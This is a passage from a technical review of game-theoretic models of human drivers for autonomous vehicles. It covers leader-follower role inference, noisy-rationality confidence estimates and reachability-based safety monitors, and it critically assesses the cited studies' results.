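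The study provides little evidence about whether drivers act as players in a game, because in three of the four versions, including both of these, cutting in is worth the same to the driver whether or not the car behind yields. The equivalent change in the merging game would replace the robot's payoffs of 4 and −20 with a single number, so the person's response could not affect the robot's choice.

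The 36-parameter version added short simulations of how the surrounding cars would move, and its accuracy fell to 66.4%. Song concludes that extra complexity does not guarantee better predictions. That may be true, but the reported scores are inconsistent. If 21.5% of cases were cut-ins and the model predicted 26% of them, its correct warnings made up 5.6% of all cases. Song reports that only 5.3% of its warnings were correct, so it would have given more warnings than there were cases. The scores for Song's benchmark, a physics-based game model that Wang and others published in 2022, have the same problem, so the claim that the new models are eleven times as precise is also unreliable.

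### Drivers who are not playing

Song notes that two scenes that look nearly identical in the recordings can end differently because a driver may be tired or distracted, which the recordings do not show. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that even game models that assume bounded rationality may fail to capture distraction, confusion and rule-breaking.

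Noisy choice doesn't cover these cases well, because it treats very harmful mistakes as almost impossible. In the merging game at β = 0.1, raising the person's penalty for a crash from 20 points to 200 would cut the predicted chance that they go in front of a merging robot from 10% to about two in a billion. A driver who is looking at a phone goes just as often however bad a crash would be, so the model underestimates the chance that they go most when a crash would be worst. Level-k reasoning and prospect theory don't solve this either, because both assume that the driver has noticed the robot and has some expectation about it.

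Rule-breaking is a less serious problem for game models. Someone who runs a red light to save time may be optimising well for a reward that puts little weight on the law. A planner could represent that driver by changing the reward, if it could tell which drivers needed the change.

The Washington study can show that anticipation improves predictions on average, but we can learn little from an average over 819 vehicles about the rare driver who never looked. Rahmani and colleagues raise another limit of any model trained on recordings, which is that the data show how people reacted to what the other cars did, but not how they would have reacted if one of those cars had acted differently. A planner needs this information to compare merging with waiting. Data like Soni and Fox's could help, because the car in their experiment chose its speed partly at random. However, their published curves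 show how often people slowed at each distance, and do not separate the responses by what the car had just done.

### Paying for a better model only when it helps

Better predictions also take longer to compute. When only the routes were known, the Washington game took a median of 2.1 seconds to solve an encounter, compared with 1.4 seconds for the independent version and 0.7 for SUMO. The average time rose from 1.9 seconds with two vehicles to 10.4 with four. This is fast enough for a simulator, because the encounters lasted about eight seconds and the code was not optimised, but too slow for a robot that has to replan several times a second.

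In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) designed a planner that switches between three models of human behavior while it drives. The last column shows how each model applies to the merging game.

| Model | What it predicts the person will do | Relative planning time | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keep the same speed and heading | 1 | Wait |
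| Turn | Whatever is best for them if the robot keeps its speed and heading | About 2 | Wait |
| Theory of Mind | Best-respond to the robot's actual plan | About 4 | Merge |

The third model is the nested optimisation that Sadigh's group used. In the merging game, the first two models, Naive and Turn, both predict that the person will go, so they lead to the same choice, but Turn takes twice as long.

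The planner subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant λ times the planning time. If the Naive model takes one unit of time, the Theory of Mind model takes four. In the merging game, the Theory of Mind model earns the robot 4 points instead of 1, so it is worth the three extra units of time when λ is below 1. Once the robot has merged, both models lead to the same plan, so the faster one is better.

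It is hard to tell how much a more computationally demanding model would help without running it. Sripathy and colleagues start from the current plan and estimate how a small change to it would affect the person's action and the robot's reward at the next step. They use the person's latest action in place of the more demanding model's prediction. The estimated gain is large if the less demanding model predicted the person badly or if the robot could do better by influencing them. The planner then switches straight to the most demanding model, because a collision may be close. It moves back down one model at a time.

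They tested the planner against a simulated driver in three situations, with 30 starting positions in each:

- Where cones narrowed the road and one car had to let the other through, the planner switched between Naive and Turn only. It earned almost as much reward as Turn in a computing time closer to Naive's.
- Where the robot had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the person yielded, the planner used Theory of Mind for the merge and little else. Its reward was close to that of using Theory of Mind throughout, with much less computation. With a higher λ, it switched later and lost some of the reward.
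- Where the person wanted to enter the robot's lane, the planner did better than the cheap models, but a higher λ again delayed the switch and the reward was much lower. Even with a low λ, it let the person in more slowly than a planner that always used Theory of Mind.

Switching therefore saved computation with little loss in performance when the better model helped immediately. It worked less well in the third situation because the robot has to make room before the person can move in, and the planner estimates the gain only one step ahead. Sripathy and colleagues also chose λ separately for each situation, with values from 0.01 to 5, so a designer would need a way to set λ for a road where all three situations occur.

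The method assumes that a model that takes longer to run is more accurate. This was true of the three models in the simulator, but not in general. In the Washington study, the model based on inverse reinforcement learning took a median of 8.1 seconds, about four times as long as the game model, and its predictions were worse.

The Washington results support using a game selectively. About 36% of the vehicles had no partner within 20 metres, and for them the game was only 0.07 metres more accurate than the independent version. A planner could check for a nearby vehicle with very little computation and run the game only when it finds one. However, Khakpour and colleagues measured only how well the models predict people. A planner that switched this way might still lose reward by starting the game too late, as Sripathy's planner did.

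## How can a robot tell whether the person is acting first or second?

A Stackelberg planner that assumes a driver will respond to the robot will predict wrongly if the driver means to go first, even if the driver is alert, judges risk accurately and chooses well. Fisac and colleagues objected in 2018 that the nested planner from Sadigh's group treats people as pure followers in this way. That planner leaves the person to do all the accommodating, which a predict-then-plan robot would do itself.

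In the merging game, a robot that assumes the driver is a follower always merges. A driver acting as leader also goes, because they expect the robot to wait. Each choice would be correct if the other were the follower, but here both get −20.

### Letting the person push back

The two-level planner that Fisac and colleagues proposed gives the person more influence over the robot. Its upper level is a game that covers five seconds in half-second steps. At each step the robot acts, and the person responds to that one action rather than to the robot's whole plan. The robot's next action depends on where the cars are after that response, so the person can affect it. For example, a driver who speeds up to close a gap can expect the robot to drop back at the next step.

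The planner solves this game backwards from the final step. For every state and robot action, it calculates the value of each response to the person, including everything that follows. It turns those values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, uses them to average the robot's own reward, and keeps the action with the highest average. Repeating this for each earlier step gives the value of every state at the start.

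Describing the two cars fully takes eight numbers, which is too many for this method, so the upper level keeps only three or four: how far ahead the robot is, how fast it is gaining, and the sideways position of one or both cars. That leaves about 74,000 states in the smaller version and 227,000 in the larger, few enough to solve in advance and store in a table. The lower level uses this table as it plans half a second of driving at a time.

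Fisac and colleagues compared the full planner with the lower level alone on a simulated two-lane highway, where the robot earned extra reward for being ahead of the person. With the lower level alone, the robot merged slowly when it started ahead. When it started behind in the next lane, it overtook but never moved across. When it started behind in the same lane, it sped up and then braked again. The full planner completed all three manoeuvres. In one version it first drove up close behind the person because, in the game's prediction, the person might move over. Its behaviour also depended on β, which sets the assumed noise in the person's choices. It overtook when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3.

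The improvement might come from looking further ahead alone, so the lower level was also tested with its horizon extended to two seconds and its search started from several different trajectories. It still failed to overtake. It braked abruptly and stayed behind a driver who held a slow, constant speed, because it kept predicting that the driver would accelerate out of its way. This suggests that the assumption about what the person knows matters, although two seconds is still much shorter than the upper level's five.

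They also tried restoring the indirect part of the gradient from Sadigh's method, which accounts for the robot's influence on the driver. In the harder merge, the robot then moved across before it had finished passing, and the cars collided. The driver in these tests was a simple simulated optimiser that could foresee the robot's next half second, so the collision suggests that treating a person as a pure follower can cause crashes, but it doesn't show how often.

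Within each half-second step, the robot still moves first and the person second. The planner lets the person influence the robot, but it does not estimate whether a particular driver intends to lead.

### Why the car in front may not be leading

Either the car in front or the car behind can be the leader, so a robot can't assign the roles from position alone. *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Khan and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) uses tailgating as an example. If the driver in front speeds up or gives way out of caution, the tailgater is leading. If the driver in front slows down, relying on the tailgater not to risk a crash, the driver in front is leading.

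Timing is a better clue but still unreliable. *Choose Your Game Wisely* treats the same vehicle repeatedly changing its behaviour first as the sign of a Stackelberg game, but a leader may not need to change anything. In the merging game, a driver who leads can hold their speed while the robot starts to move over and then gives up. Only the robot visibly changes its behaviour, so timing alone might make the robot appear to be leading.

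### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

A more direct approach is to ask how well each role explains what the person did. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, give a formula for each. Write ρ for the person's role. A follower chooses noisily, given what the robot is actually doing:

$$P(u_H\mid x^0,u_R,\rho=\text{follower})\;\propto\;e^{\beta R_H(x^0,\,u_H,\,u_R)}$$

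A leader also chooses noisily, but scores each option by the response they expect from the robot:

$$P(u_H\mid x^0,\rho=\text{leader})\;\propto\;e^{\beta R_H(x^0,\,u_H,\,u_R^*(x^0,u_H))}$$

Here $u_R^*(x^0,u_H)$ is the robot's best response to $u_H$. The robot's actual plan $u_R$ appears in the first formula but not in the second. After watching the person, the robot updates its belief in each role by Bayes' rule:

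$$b'(\rho)\;\propto\;P(u_H\mid x^0,u_R,\rho)\;b(\rho)$$

In the merging game, a leader compares a payoff of 4 for going with a payoff of 2 for yielding, whatever the robot is doing. A follower compares the payoffs for the robot's actual move. With β = 0.1, the two formulas give these probabilities.

| What the robot is doing | Chance that a follower yields | Chance that a leader yields |
|---|---|---|
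| Merging | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Waiting | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If the person yields when the robot merges, the odds that they are a follower double. If the robot waits, it learns almost nothing from whether the person yields or goes, since leaders and followers both prefer to go when the way is clear. A cautious robot that waits until it knows the person's role may therefore never learn it. The robot can instead edge forward and watch how the person responds, choosing its action partly for what it will learn.

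How sure the robot needs to be depends on its own rewards. Suppose that drivers in both roles choose without error, and let $p$ be the probability that the person is a follower. If the robot merges, a follower yields and a leader goes, so merging is worth $4p-20(1-p)=24p-20$. If the robot waits, both go, so waiting is worth 1. The robot should merge only if

$$24p-20>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\quad p>0.875$$

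Allowing for noise at β = 0.1 raises the threshold to about 0.91, mainly because even a follower then sometimes fails to yield.

Suppose the robot has started to edge over, and that in any second a follower slows down with probability 0.8 and a leader with probability 0.2. The robot initially considers the two roles equally likely. If the person slows for one second, the probability that they are a follower rises to 0.80. Merging is then worth −0.8, so the robot should not commit to it yet. If the person also slows in the next second, the probability rises to 0.94 and merging is worth about 2.6, so the robot should merge.

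### What role inference takes on a real road

On a real road the person chooses a whole trajectory, so the leader's formula takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out its own best response to every trajectory the person might have taken. Tian and colleagues limit this computation by comparing the person's behaviour with a limited set of sampled trajectories. The sample can affect the conclusion, just as near-duplicate options do in other Boltzmann models. At β = 0.1, for example, a follower is twice as likely as a leader to yield to a merge, but 2.8 times as likely if the sample splits "go" into two nearly identical trajectories.

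The robot updates its belief by looking back over the last two seconds, so it knows what it did during them. The follower's formula assumes that the person also knew, from the start of those two seconds, what the robot would do. But a follower who notices the robot late may keep driving as before for a second or more, which looks like leading.

A robot that uses Bayes' rule also has to divide its belief between the two roles, even if neither fits. A driver looking at a phone, for example, is neither leading nor following, so Tian and colleagues infer β together with the role. In their simulations, this belief controlled how cautious a separate safety check was, but the planner still assumed that the person was a follower.

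### Followers who guard against the worst

The follower in these formulas sees what the robot is doing and responds at once, but real drivers need time to react. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes that drivers can take another car's action into account only at the next time step. Since the follower can't see the leader's current action, it chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The leader knows this, so it predicts the follower's action and picks the best response.

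In the merging game, a person acting as follower yields, because the worst result of yielding is 0 and the worst result of going is −20. A robot acting as leader predicts this and merges. If the roles are reversed, the robot could lose 20 points by merging and can't lose any by waiting, so it waits and the person goes. So far the results are the same as in a true Stackelberg game.

The two kinds of follower differ when the robot waits. A Stackelberg follower sees the robot waiting and goes. The follower in this game yields anyway, because its choice doesn't depend on what the robot does, so both cars stand still. This follower is also easier to tell from a leader, because a leader goes when the robot waits. Since waiting now gains the robot nothing against a follower, it has more reason to merge, and its threshold for merging falls from 0.875 to 0.84.

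A follower that stops need not stay stopped, because the drivers choose again at every time step. Once the other car can no longer reach the crossing in time to cause a collision, whatever it does, the follower can go. Li and colleagues distinguish their model from a simple rule under which followers wait until leaders have passed. In their model, a follower can enter a junction while the leader is still in it if their paths hardly conflict.

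A true Stackelberg game has exactly one leader. In the merging game, each driver can lead or follow whichever role the other takes, and the four combinations produce the four cells of the payoff table. The drivers crash if both lead and stand still if both follow. The game can therefore represent a misunderstanding about who goes first, which a Stackelberg game can't do.

Li and colleagues use right-of-way rules to assign the leader and follower roles. If both cars are already inside the junction, the one nearer its exit leads. Otherwise, the one nearer its entrance leads. If the drivers can't tell which distance is shorter, the car on the right leads. If that rule doesn't determine a leader, a car going straight leads a turning car. When no rule applies, both drivers act as followers.

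These rules work on pairs of cars and can contradict each other in a group. If four cars reach a four-way junction together, each has another car on its right, so every driver leads one neighbour and follows the other. Li and colleagues note that this situation is hard for human drivers too and can end in deadlock. In their model, each driver scores an action separately against every other car and rates the action by the lowest of those scores, which avoids solving one large game. They built the model to simulate traffic for testing automated cars, where a designer may reasonably decide who leads. A robot in real traffic still has to find out whether the other driver is applying the same rules.

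### Following the leader through a manoeuvre

Khan and Fridovich-Keil infer which of two cars is leading from how they move, and allow the leader to change partway through an encounter. Their method, the Stackelberg Leadership Filter, repeatedly predicts how the cars would move under each possible leader and compares the predictions with how they actually move.

To make a prediction, the robot has to solve a Stackelberg game between two moving cars. Tian and colleagues solve open-loop games, but Khan and Fridovich-Keil solve feedback games, in which the players adjust at every step. Like the solver that Mehr and colleagues built for noisy players, Khan and Fridovich-Keil's solver repeatedly solves a linear-quadratic approximation of the game and adjusts its estimate of the trajectories. It converged in all 100 trials on a test game, after an average of 1,133 iterations, but there is no proof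 that it always will.

The filter keeps track of its uncertainty with particles, each of which is one guess about the cars' true positions and speeds and about which car is leading. At every time step, the filter does four things:

1. It gives each particle a small chance, 2% in the tests, of changing its leader.
2. It solves the game from each particle's state with that particle's leader, which predicts where the cars should be next.
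3. It gives more weight to particles whose predictions are close to the measured positions.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the good ones and discards the rest.

The share of the weight held by particles that name a car as leader is the probability that this car is leading.

Allowing a small chance that the role changes keeps the filter's probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1. In the example above, suppose the person slows for ten seconds and then holds their speed. A robot that treats the role as fixed needs nine more seconds before the probability that the person is a follower falls below 0.875. A robot that allows a 2% chance of a change each second needs only two.

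Khan and Fridovich-Keil first tested the filter on a ten-second game in which a shepherd wants a sheep to be near the barn and the sheep wants to be near the shepherd. They generated movements with the shepherd as leader, so they knew the right answer, and ran the filter 100 times. At first it tended to identify the sheep as the leader. It strongly favoured the shepherd between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, and after 4.5 seconds its estimate was completely uncertain.

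Both failures could happen on a road. Early on, the filter predicted only 1.5 seconds ahead, and over that time its predictions were nearly straight lines that showed little of the leader's effect. Later, the players were close to the barn and had little left to do, so random disturbances and measurement errors hid the small movements that would have shown who was leading. Predicting further ahead helps with the first problem but takes more computation.

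The filter was then tested on two simulated driving scenes. In the first, one car followed another for 2.5 seconds, then overtook it and moved back in ahead. The probability of leading shifted from the overtaken car to the one that passed it. In the second, two cars merged into one lane. The filter identified the car that started ahead and merged first as the leader, even though that car delayed its merge and the filter's game penalized delay.

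Khan and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that neither scene has a true leader to check against, and judge the answers by what right-of-way would suggest. This only weakly tests their argument that position doesn't determine leadership, because a rule that always picks the car in front as the leader would have passed in both scenes. In the first scene, the overtaken car also held a constant speed, so it never responded to the other car. A harder test would use two scenes with the same positions but different leaders, as in their tailgating example.

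The filter also requires both drivers' costs in advance. For example, a follower who is sure that the robot will brake may still go in front of it, and a filter that assumes the usual payoff of −20 would wrongly classify that driver as the leader. This mistake is harmless in the merging game because the robot should wait in either case. Costs can be inferred from behaviour, but Khan and Fridovich-Keil leave open whether a robot could infer costs and roles together fast enough.

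The method is already slow with two cars. The driving tests used 100 particles, and in the merge each particle took about one second to compute per step. Processing them one after another would take more than a minute and a half for every twentieth of a second of driving. The particles could be processed in parallel, and similar game-solving filters have taken less than a tenth of a second per step. Extending the method beyond two cars is harder, because the number of possible leadership orders grows exponentially with the number of cars.

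### Persuading a driver to change role

The filter allows the leader to change but treats the change as random. A driver may also change role because of what the robot does. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) adds this to the game that Li and colleagues designed. In the new model, the driver watches the robot, estimates by Bayes' rule whether it is acting as leader or follower, and tends to take the opposite role. A driver who had meant to go first may therefore yield to a robot that seems to be leading.

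When planning, the robot considers two possible roles for the driver now and two after a short interval, when the driver has seen how the robot moves and may have changed their mind, which makes four possible futures. Among plans with at least a 98% chance of keeping a safe distance, it chooses the one with the highest average reward across these futures. A plan that starts assertively can score well because it makes the driver more likely to yield later.

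He and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a junction, both about 20 metres away and travelling at about 4 metres per second, with 1,000 runs in each condition. When the driver started as leader and both cars used the leader-follower game without persuasion, the robot never arrived first. With the persuasive planner, it arrived first in 87.8% of runs. The difference is large partly because the non-persuasive robot always started in the role opposite to the driver's, so it started as follower whenever the driver started as leader.

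They then varied the driver's chance of switching when the other role seems more suitable, and the chance that the robot assumes.

| Driver's actual chance of switching | Chance the robot assumes | Robot first when the driver starts as leader | Robot first when the driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 96.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
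| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 38.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0% | 1.2% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch made little difference. One likely reason is that the simulated driver reconsiders repeatedly. A driver with a 30% chance of switching each time has an 83% chance of switching within five rounds.

When the robot slightly underestimated the chance that a leading driver would give way, it stopped trying to persuade drivers altogether. He and colleagues attribute the sudden drop between assumed chances of 0.98 and 0.95 to the safety limit. If the robot thinks that 5% of leading drivers will refuse to give way, a plan that depends on their giving way can break the 98% requirement. In the merging game, average reward alone would justify trying to persuade a driver whenever the chance of a switch exceeded 0.875, but requiring a 98% chance of avoiding a crash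 would raise that threshold to 0.98. The robot also starts out unsure of the driver's role, so it holds back even with drivers who were ready to yield. At an assumed chance of 0.70, 98.8% of drivers who started as followers went first.

This is a problem in practice because the planner persuades people only if the assumed chance that they can be persuaded is almost 1, and a realistic estimate for real drivers would probably be lower than 0.98. A designer could restore the persuasion by setting the assumed chance to 1, but the safety limit would then depend on a number the designer knew was wrong. No run ended in a collision or broke the safety limit, but no people took part, and every simulated driver followed the same kind of model that the robot uses. A real driver who sees the robot pressing forward might speed up instead of yielding.

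Each time the robot replans, it also assumes that the driver has no opinion yet about whether the robot is leading, even if the driver has been watching it for several seconds. Nothing carries over to the next encounter either, although people who meet the same robot repeatedly may learn which role to take.

### When the designer assigns the roles

Some recent controllers do not infer roles. The one in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (September 2026) drives one-tenth-scale cars through a junction and takes the role as an input. A car set to follow computes what the leader should do and responds to that, regardless of which role the other car is set to play.

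When one car was set as the leader and the other as the follower, the leader went first and the follower yielded, both in simulation and with the physical cars. When both cars were followers, both stopped. When both were leaders, the physical cars collided because each expected the other to yield.

The researchers report that two leaders resolved the same conflict safely in simulation, and attribute the difference to errors in the physical cars' estimates of position and speed. This is doubtful because, by their own figures, the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other in the simulated run, closer than two cars of that size could get without touching. The simulation may have contained the same collision without counting it.

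A car's assigned role as leader or follower doesn't always decide which car goes first. A car set to lead still gave way to another car that crossed at a constant speed without reacting, because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed the advantage of going first. The role mattered more after the danger had passed. When the other car approached quickly and then braked, a leader went ahead once the junction was clear, while a follower stayed where it was.

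The physical cars used at most 0.76 of the 10 milliseconds available at each control step to choose an action. At that speed, a car could solve the game once for each role and compare both predictions with what the other driver did, instead of relying on a role setting that the other driver has never seen.

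## What should a robot do when the person fits none of its models?

Suppose a driver eases off the accelerator for two seconds while reading a message on a phone. In the role-inference example, this raises the probability that they are a follower to 0.94, so the robot merges in front of a driver who hasn't seen it.

Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the mistake because it only compares the models with each other. Suppose the robot sees an action that a follower would take one time in 1,000 and a leader one time in 10,000. Both models explain the action poorly, but it is ten times as likely under the follower model, so a robot that started with equal belief in the two roles now gives "follower" a probability of 0.91. That is above the 0.875 that the robot needs to merge if it expects followers always to yield.

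*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in robots that learn from being pushed. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry a cup close to the table. The robot's list of things the person might care about doesn't include distance from the table, but an ordinary belief update would still attribute the push to something on the list.

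### Using β as model confidence

A robot can detect a bad fit by treating β as unknown and updating its belief about β as the person acts. Under noisily rational choice, a high β makes bad actions almost impossible, so a single bad action is strong evidence against a high β. If the person keeps taking actions that are bad under the model, the robot's belief moves towards low values of β, which predict less orderly behaviour. The robot can then use β as its model confidence, a running estimate of how well its human model explains what the person does.

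In the merging game, let the robot start with equal belief in three values of β. It merges, and the person goes.

| β | Belief before | Chance that the person goes after a merge | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.33 | about 3 in 10 billion | nearly 0 |

Before this encounter, the robot expected the person to yield to a merge 88% of the time. Merging was worth 1.2 and waiting 0.71, so merging was the better choice. Afterwards, the robot expects them to yield 79% of the time. Merging is now worth −0.97 and waiting 0.56, so it should wait next time. The robot should be less sure of its predictions whether the person is careless or its own model is wrong, so it doesn't need to determine which is true.

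The robot's confidence can fall no further than the lowest β on the list. If this person goes every time, the robot settles on β = 0.05 and still expects them to yield 75% of the time.

Confidence can also be very slow to recover. After that one "go", the person would have to yield to almost 190 merges in a row before β = 1 seemed as likely as β = 0.1. As with roles that may change, the robot can fix this by moving its belief slightly back towards equal probabilities after each observation. Moving it 2% of the way each time cuts the wait to about 20 merges.

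### A drone among people who ignore it

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β in this way for a small drone flying around a person on foot. In the drone's model, the person walks straight to a known goal without reacting to the drone. The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β. When confidence in the model is high, the drone predicts a narrow path to the goal, and when confidence is low, the prediction spreads out in all directions. The planner rejects any point on its route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

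They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. All three versions did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't in the model, the adaptive drone kept a similar distance and was several seconds faster.

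Oddly, the drone with a fixed low confidence flew closer to people than the adaptive one did, possibly because a very uncertain prediction puts little probability on any single spot. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square room, the chance that they are within the 0.3-metre collision square is about 0.7%, which is under the limit. The planner adds a margin for the drone's own tracking errors, which raises this figure. So a limit on collision probability doesn't always make an uncertain robot cautious.

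The drone also underestimates its risk, because it uses the highest chance of a collision at any one moment instead of the chance over the whole route. It would rate a route with ten moments of 1% risk at 1%, although the total risk could be close to 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

### Guarding against the worst case

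A robot can also handle a person who fits none of its models by guarding against everything that person could physically do. A safety monitor does this separately from the planner, overriding it only when a collision is about to become unavoidable.

To find that point, the monitor computes a backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the person could force a collision within some time limit, however well the robot drives. Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the gap between the cars, with zero or less meaning a collision. Working backwards from the time limit, the monitor computes the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee:

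$$V_t(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{u_R}\min_{u_H\in\mathcal U_H}V_{t+1}\big(f(x,u_R,u_H)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f$ gives the next state and $\mathcal U_H$ is the set of controls available to the person. In this zero-sum game, the robot picks its best control, and the person, modeled as trying to crash, replies with the control that is worst for the robot. States where $V$ is zero or less are unsafe.

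For example, suppose the robot has just pulled in ahead of a driver and both cars are travelling at the same speed. The robot can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and the driver at up to 5. In two seconds the driver could close a gap of 6 metres, so any smaller gap is unsafe. If the monitor could rule out accelerations above 3, only gaps under 2 metres would be unsafe.

Without such limits on the person's behavior, the monitor blocks many reasonable merges. In the merging game, a robot that guards against the worst case always waits, which is the frozen robot problem again.

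### Relaxing the worst case while the model fits

Tian and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but shrink $\mathcal U_H$ when the person's behaviour fits a game model. Their monitor repeats these steps as the cars move:

1. It looks back over the last two seconds and updates a joint belief over the person's role ρ and β. With two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), there are six combinations. The role likelihoods are the ones for leaders and followers given earlier.
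2. It predicts the person's next two seconds by averaging over the six combinations, and discards any trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate in the trajectories that remain. These become the limits on what the person can do.
4. It looks up the backward reachable set for those limits in a collection computed in advance.
5. If the other car reaches the edge of that set, the monitor overrides the planner with the control that best avoids a collision.

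If the person behaves like a follower with a high β, only trajectories that make room for the robot remain after step 2, so the unsafe set is small. If their behaviour fits neither role, the robot's belief shifts to β = 0.1 and its predictions become nearly uniform. Few trajectories are then improbable enough to discard, so the limits widen and the monitor again guards against almost anything the person's car can do.

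Tian and colleagues compared this adaptive monitor with one that always guards against the worst case. They simulated a rational player, a noisy player, and a distracted driver who held the same controls throughout. Each row of the table averages 20 encounters. Overrides are how often the monitor took control, and the last column shows how much more reward the robot earned with the adaptive monitor.

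| Scenario and driver | Overrides, worst-case monitor | Overrides, adaptive monitor | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, rational | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway, rational | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

Neither the adaptive monitor nor the worst-case monitor allowed a collision. With the rational driver in the roundabout, the adaptive monitor cut overrides by about 80%. With the distracted driver, it intervened almost as often as the worst-case monitor, as it should when the model doesn't fit the driver.

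Two further roundabout tests show that the monitor needs both the game model and the confidence estimate. When it inferred the role but not β, the collision rate with the distracted driver was 25, apparently a percentage, and overrides fell to 11.3. The monitor had ruled out controls that the driver later used.

When the robot inferred β but used a human model in which people never react to it, as the drone did, it had no collisions with the rational driver. But overrides stayed at 24.7, slightly more than with the worst-case monitor. The human model treats a driver who slows to let the robot in as erratic, so confidence stays low even when the driver is cooperating.

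Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive monitor's unsafe sets were significantly smaller than the worst-case ones, and it flagged significantly fewer encounters as unsafe. It still flagged some that the drivers had handled themselves. They then computed the smallest set their method could have produced, using the controls each driver later applied. Even with this set, the monitor was more cautious than real drivers.

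The replay is good evidence that the monitor would intervene less often in real traffic, but it provides little evidence about safety. Tian and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their sets were larger on average than the smallest possible ones, but a set that is large enough on average can still be too small when a driver does something unexpected.

### Where the protection could fail

Twenty encounters without a collision are limited evidence of safety. Even if the true collision rate were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in twenty encounters. The distracted driver was also easy to guard against, because someone who holds the same controls never swerves or suddenly speeds up.

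The return to worst-case protection also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the merging game, if the person lost 200 points in a crash instead of 20, a follower would almost never go after a merge, even at β = 0.1. A monitor that assigned nearly all its probability to the driver being a follower would then discard "go" even at its lowest confidence level. The number of sampled trajectories matters too. With more than 1,000 equally likely trajectories, each would have a probability below 0.001, and the rule would discard them all.

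The monitor's delay is harder to fix by choosing better numbers. A driver who has been making room for the robot may pick up a phone, and for the next second or so the monitor still relies mostly on the driver's earlier behaviour. In the two-action merging game, the first evidence that a driver won't yield is the crash. A real merge gives earlier signs, such as a driver failing to slow down, but at 15 metres per second, each second of delay uses up 15 metres of road.

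A driver on a phone may even fit one of the models, because someone who holds their speed whatever the robot does looks like a confident leader. β could therefore stay high. Bobu and colleagues warn more generally that a robot without the right explanation for a person's behaviour may treat the mismatch as slight noise, especially when its list of hypotheses is long and flexible. They expect that only much more varied evidence would expose the error.

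The monitor also prevents crashes without improving the plan. The planner still modeled the distracted driver as a follower, so the robot kept trying to merge in front of them and the monitor kept stopping it. If the planner had used the monitor's belief, the robot might have waited and gained more than 0.06% in reward.

### Finer levels of confidence

Later work addresses several of these limits, starting with the three fixed values of β. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) computes a family of reachable sets in advance, so a robot can look up the one for its current confidence. In one simulation, a person walks around an obstacle, the robot's confidence drops, the set of places the person might reach expands, and the robot takes a wider path.

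*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies this to a neural network that predicts how cars will move. β can take any value from 0.03 to 1. At 1, the robot uses the network's prediction unchanged, and as β falls, the range of predicted controls widens. The robot avoids every state that the other driver could reach in the next three seconds, and looking up that set takes about four milliseconds.

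They tested it on two scenes from recorded traffic that they expected the network to predict badly. In one, a car made a U-turn from the far-right lane as the simulated robot approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence estimate, the robot detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked smoothly to a halt. Without it, the robot detected the danger at 10 metres, braked as hard as it could and hit the other car. The outcomes were the same in the second scene, in which a driver ran a stop sign.

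Two scenes are too few to show how often the robot would brake unnecessarily, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand on these same scenes. The set is also not a true worst case, because it allows for only the central 7.5% of the network's distribution for each control at full confidence, and about 41% of that original distribution at the lowest confidence. But it assumes that the driver might hold the most extreme of these controls for seconds at a time, so it covers more than those percentages suggest.

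### Planning for the delay

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate the longest a robot could take to work out what a person is doing. They treat the robot's belief as part of the state, as *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) did, and look for the human behaviour that most delays the robot's learning.

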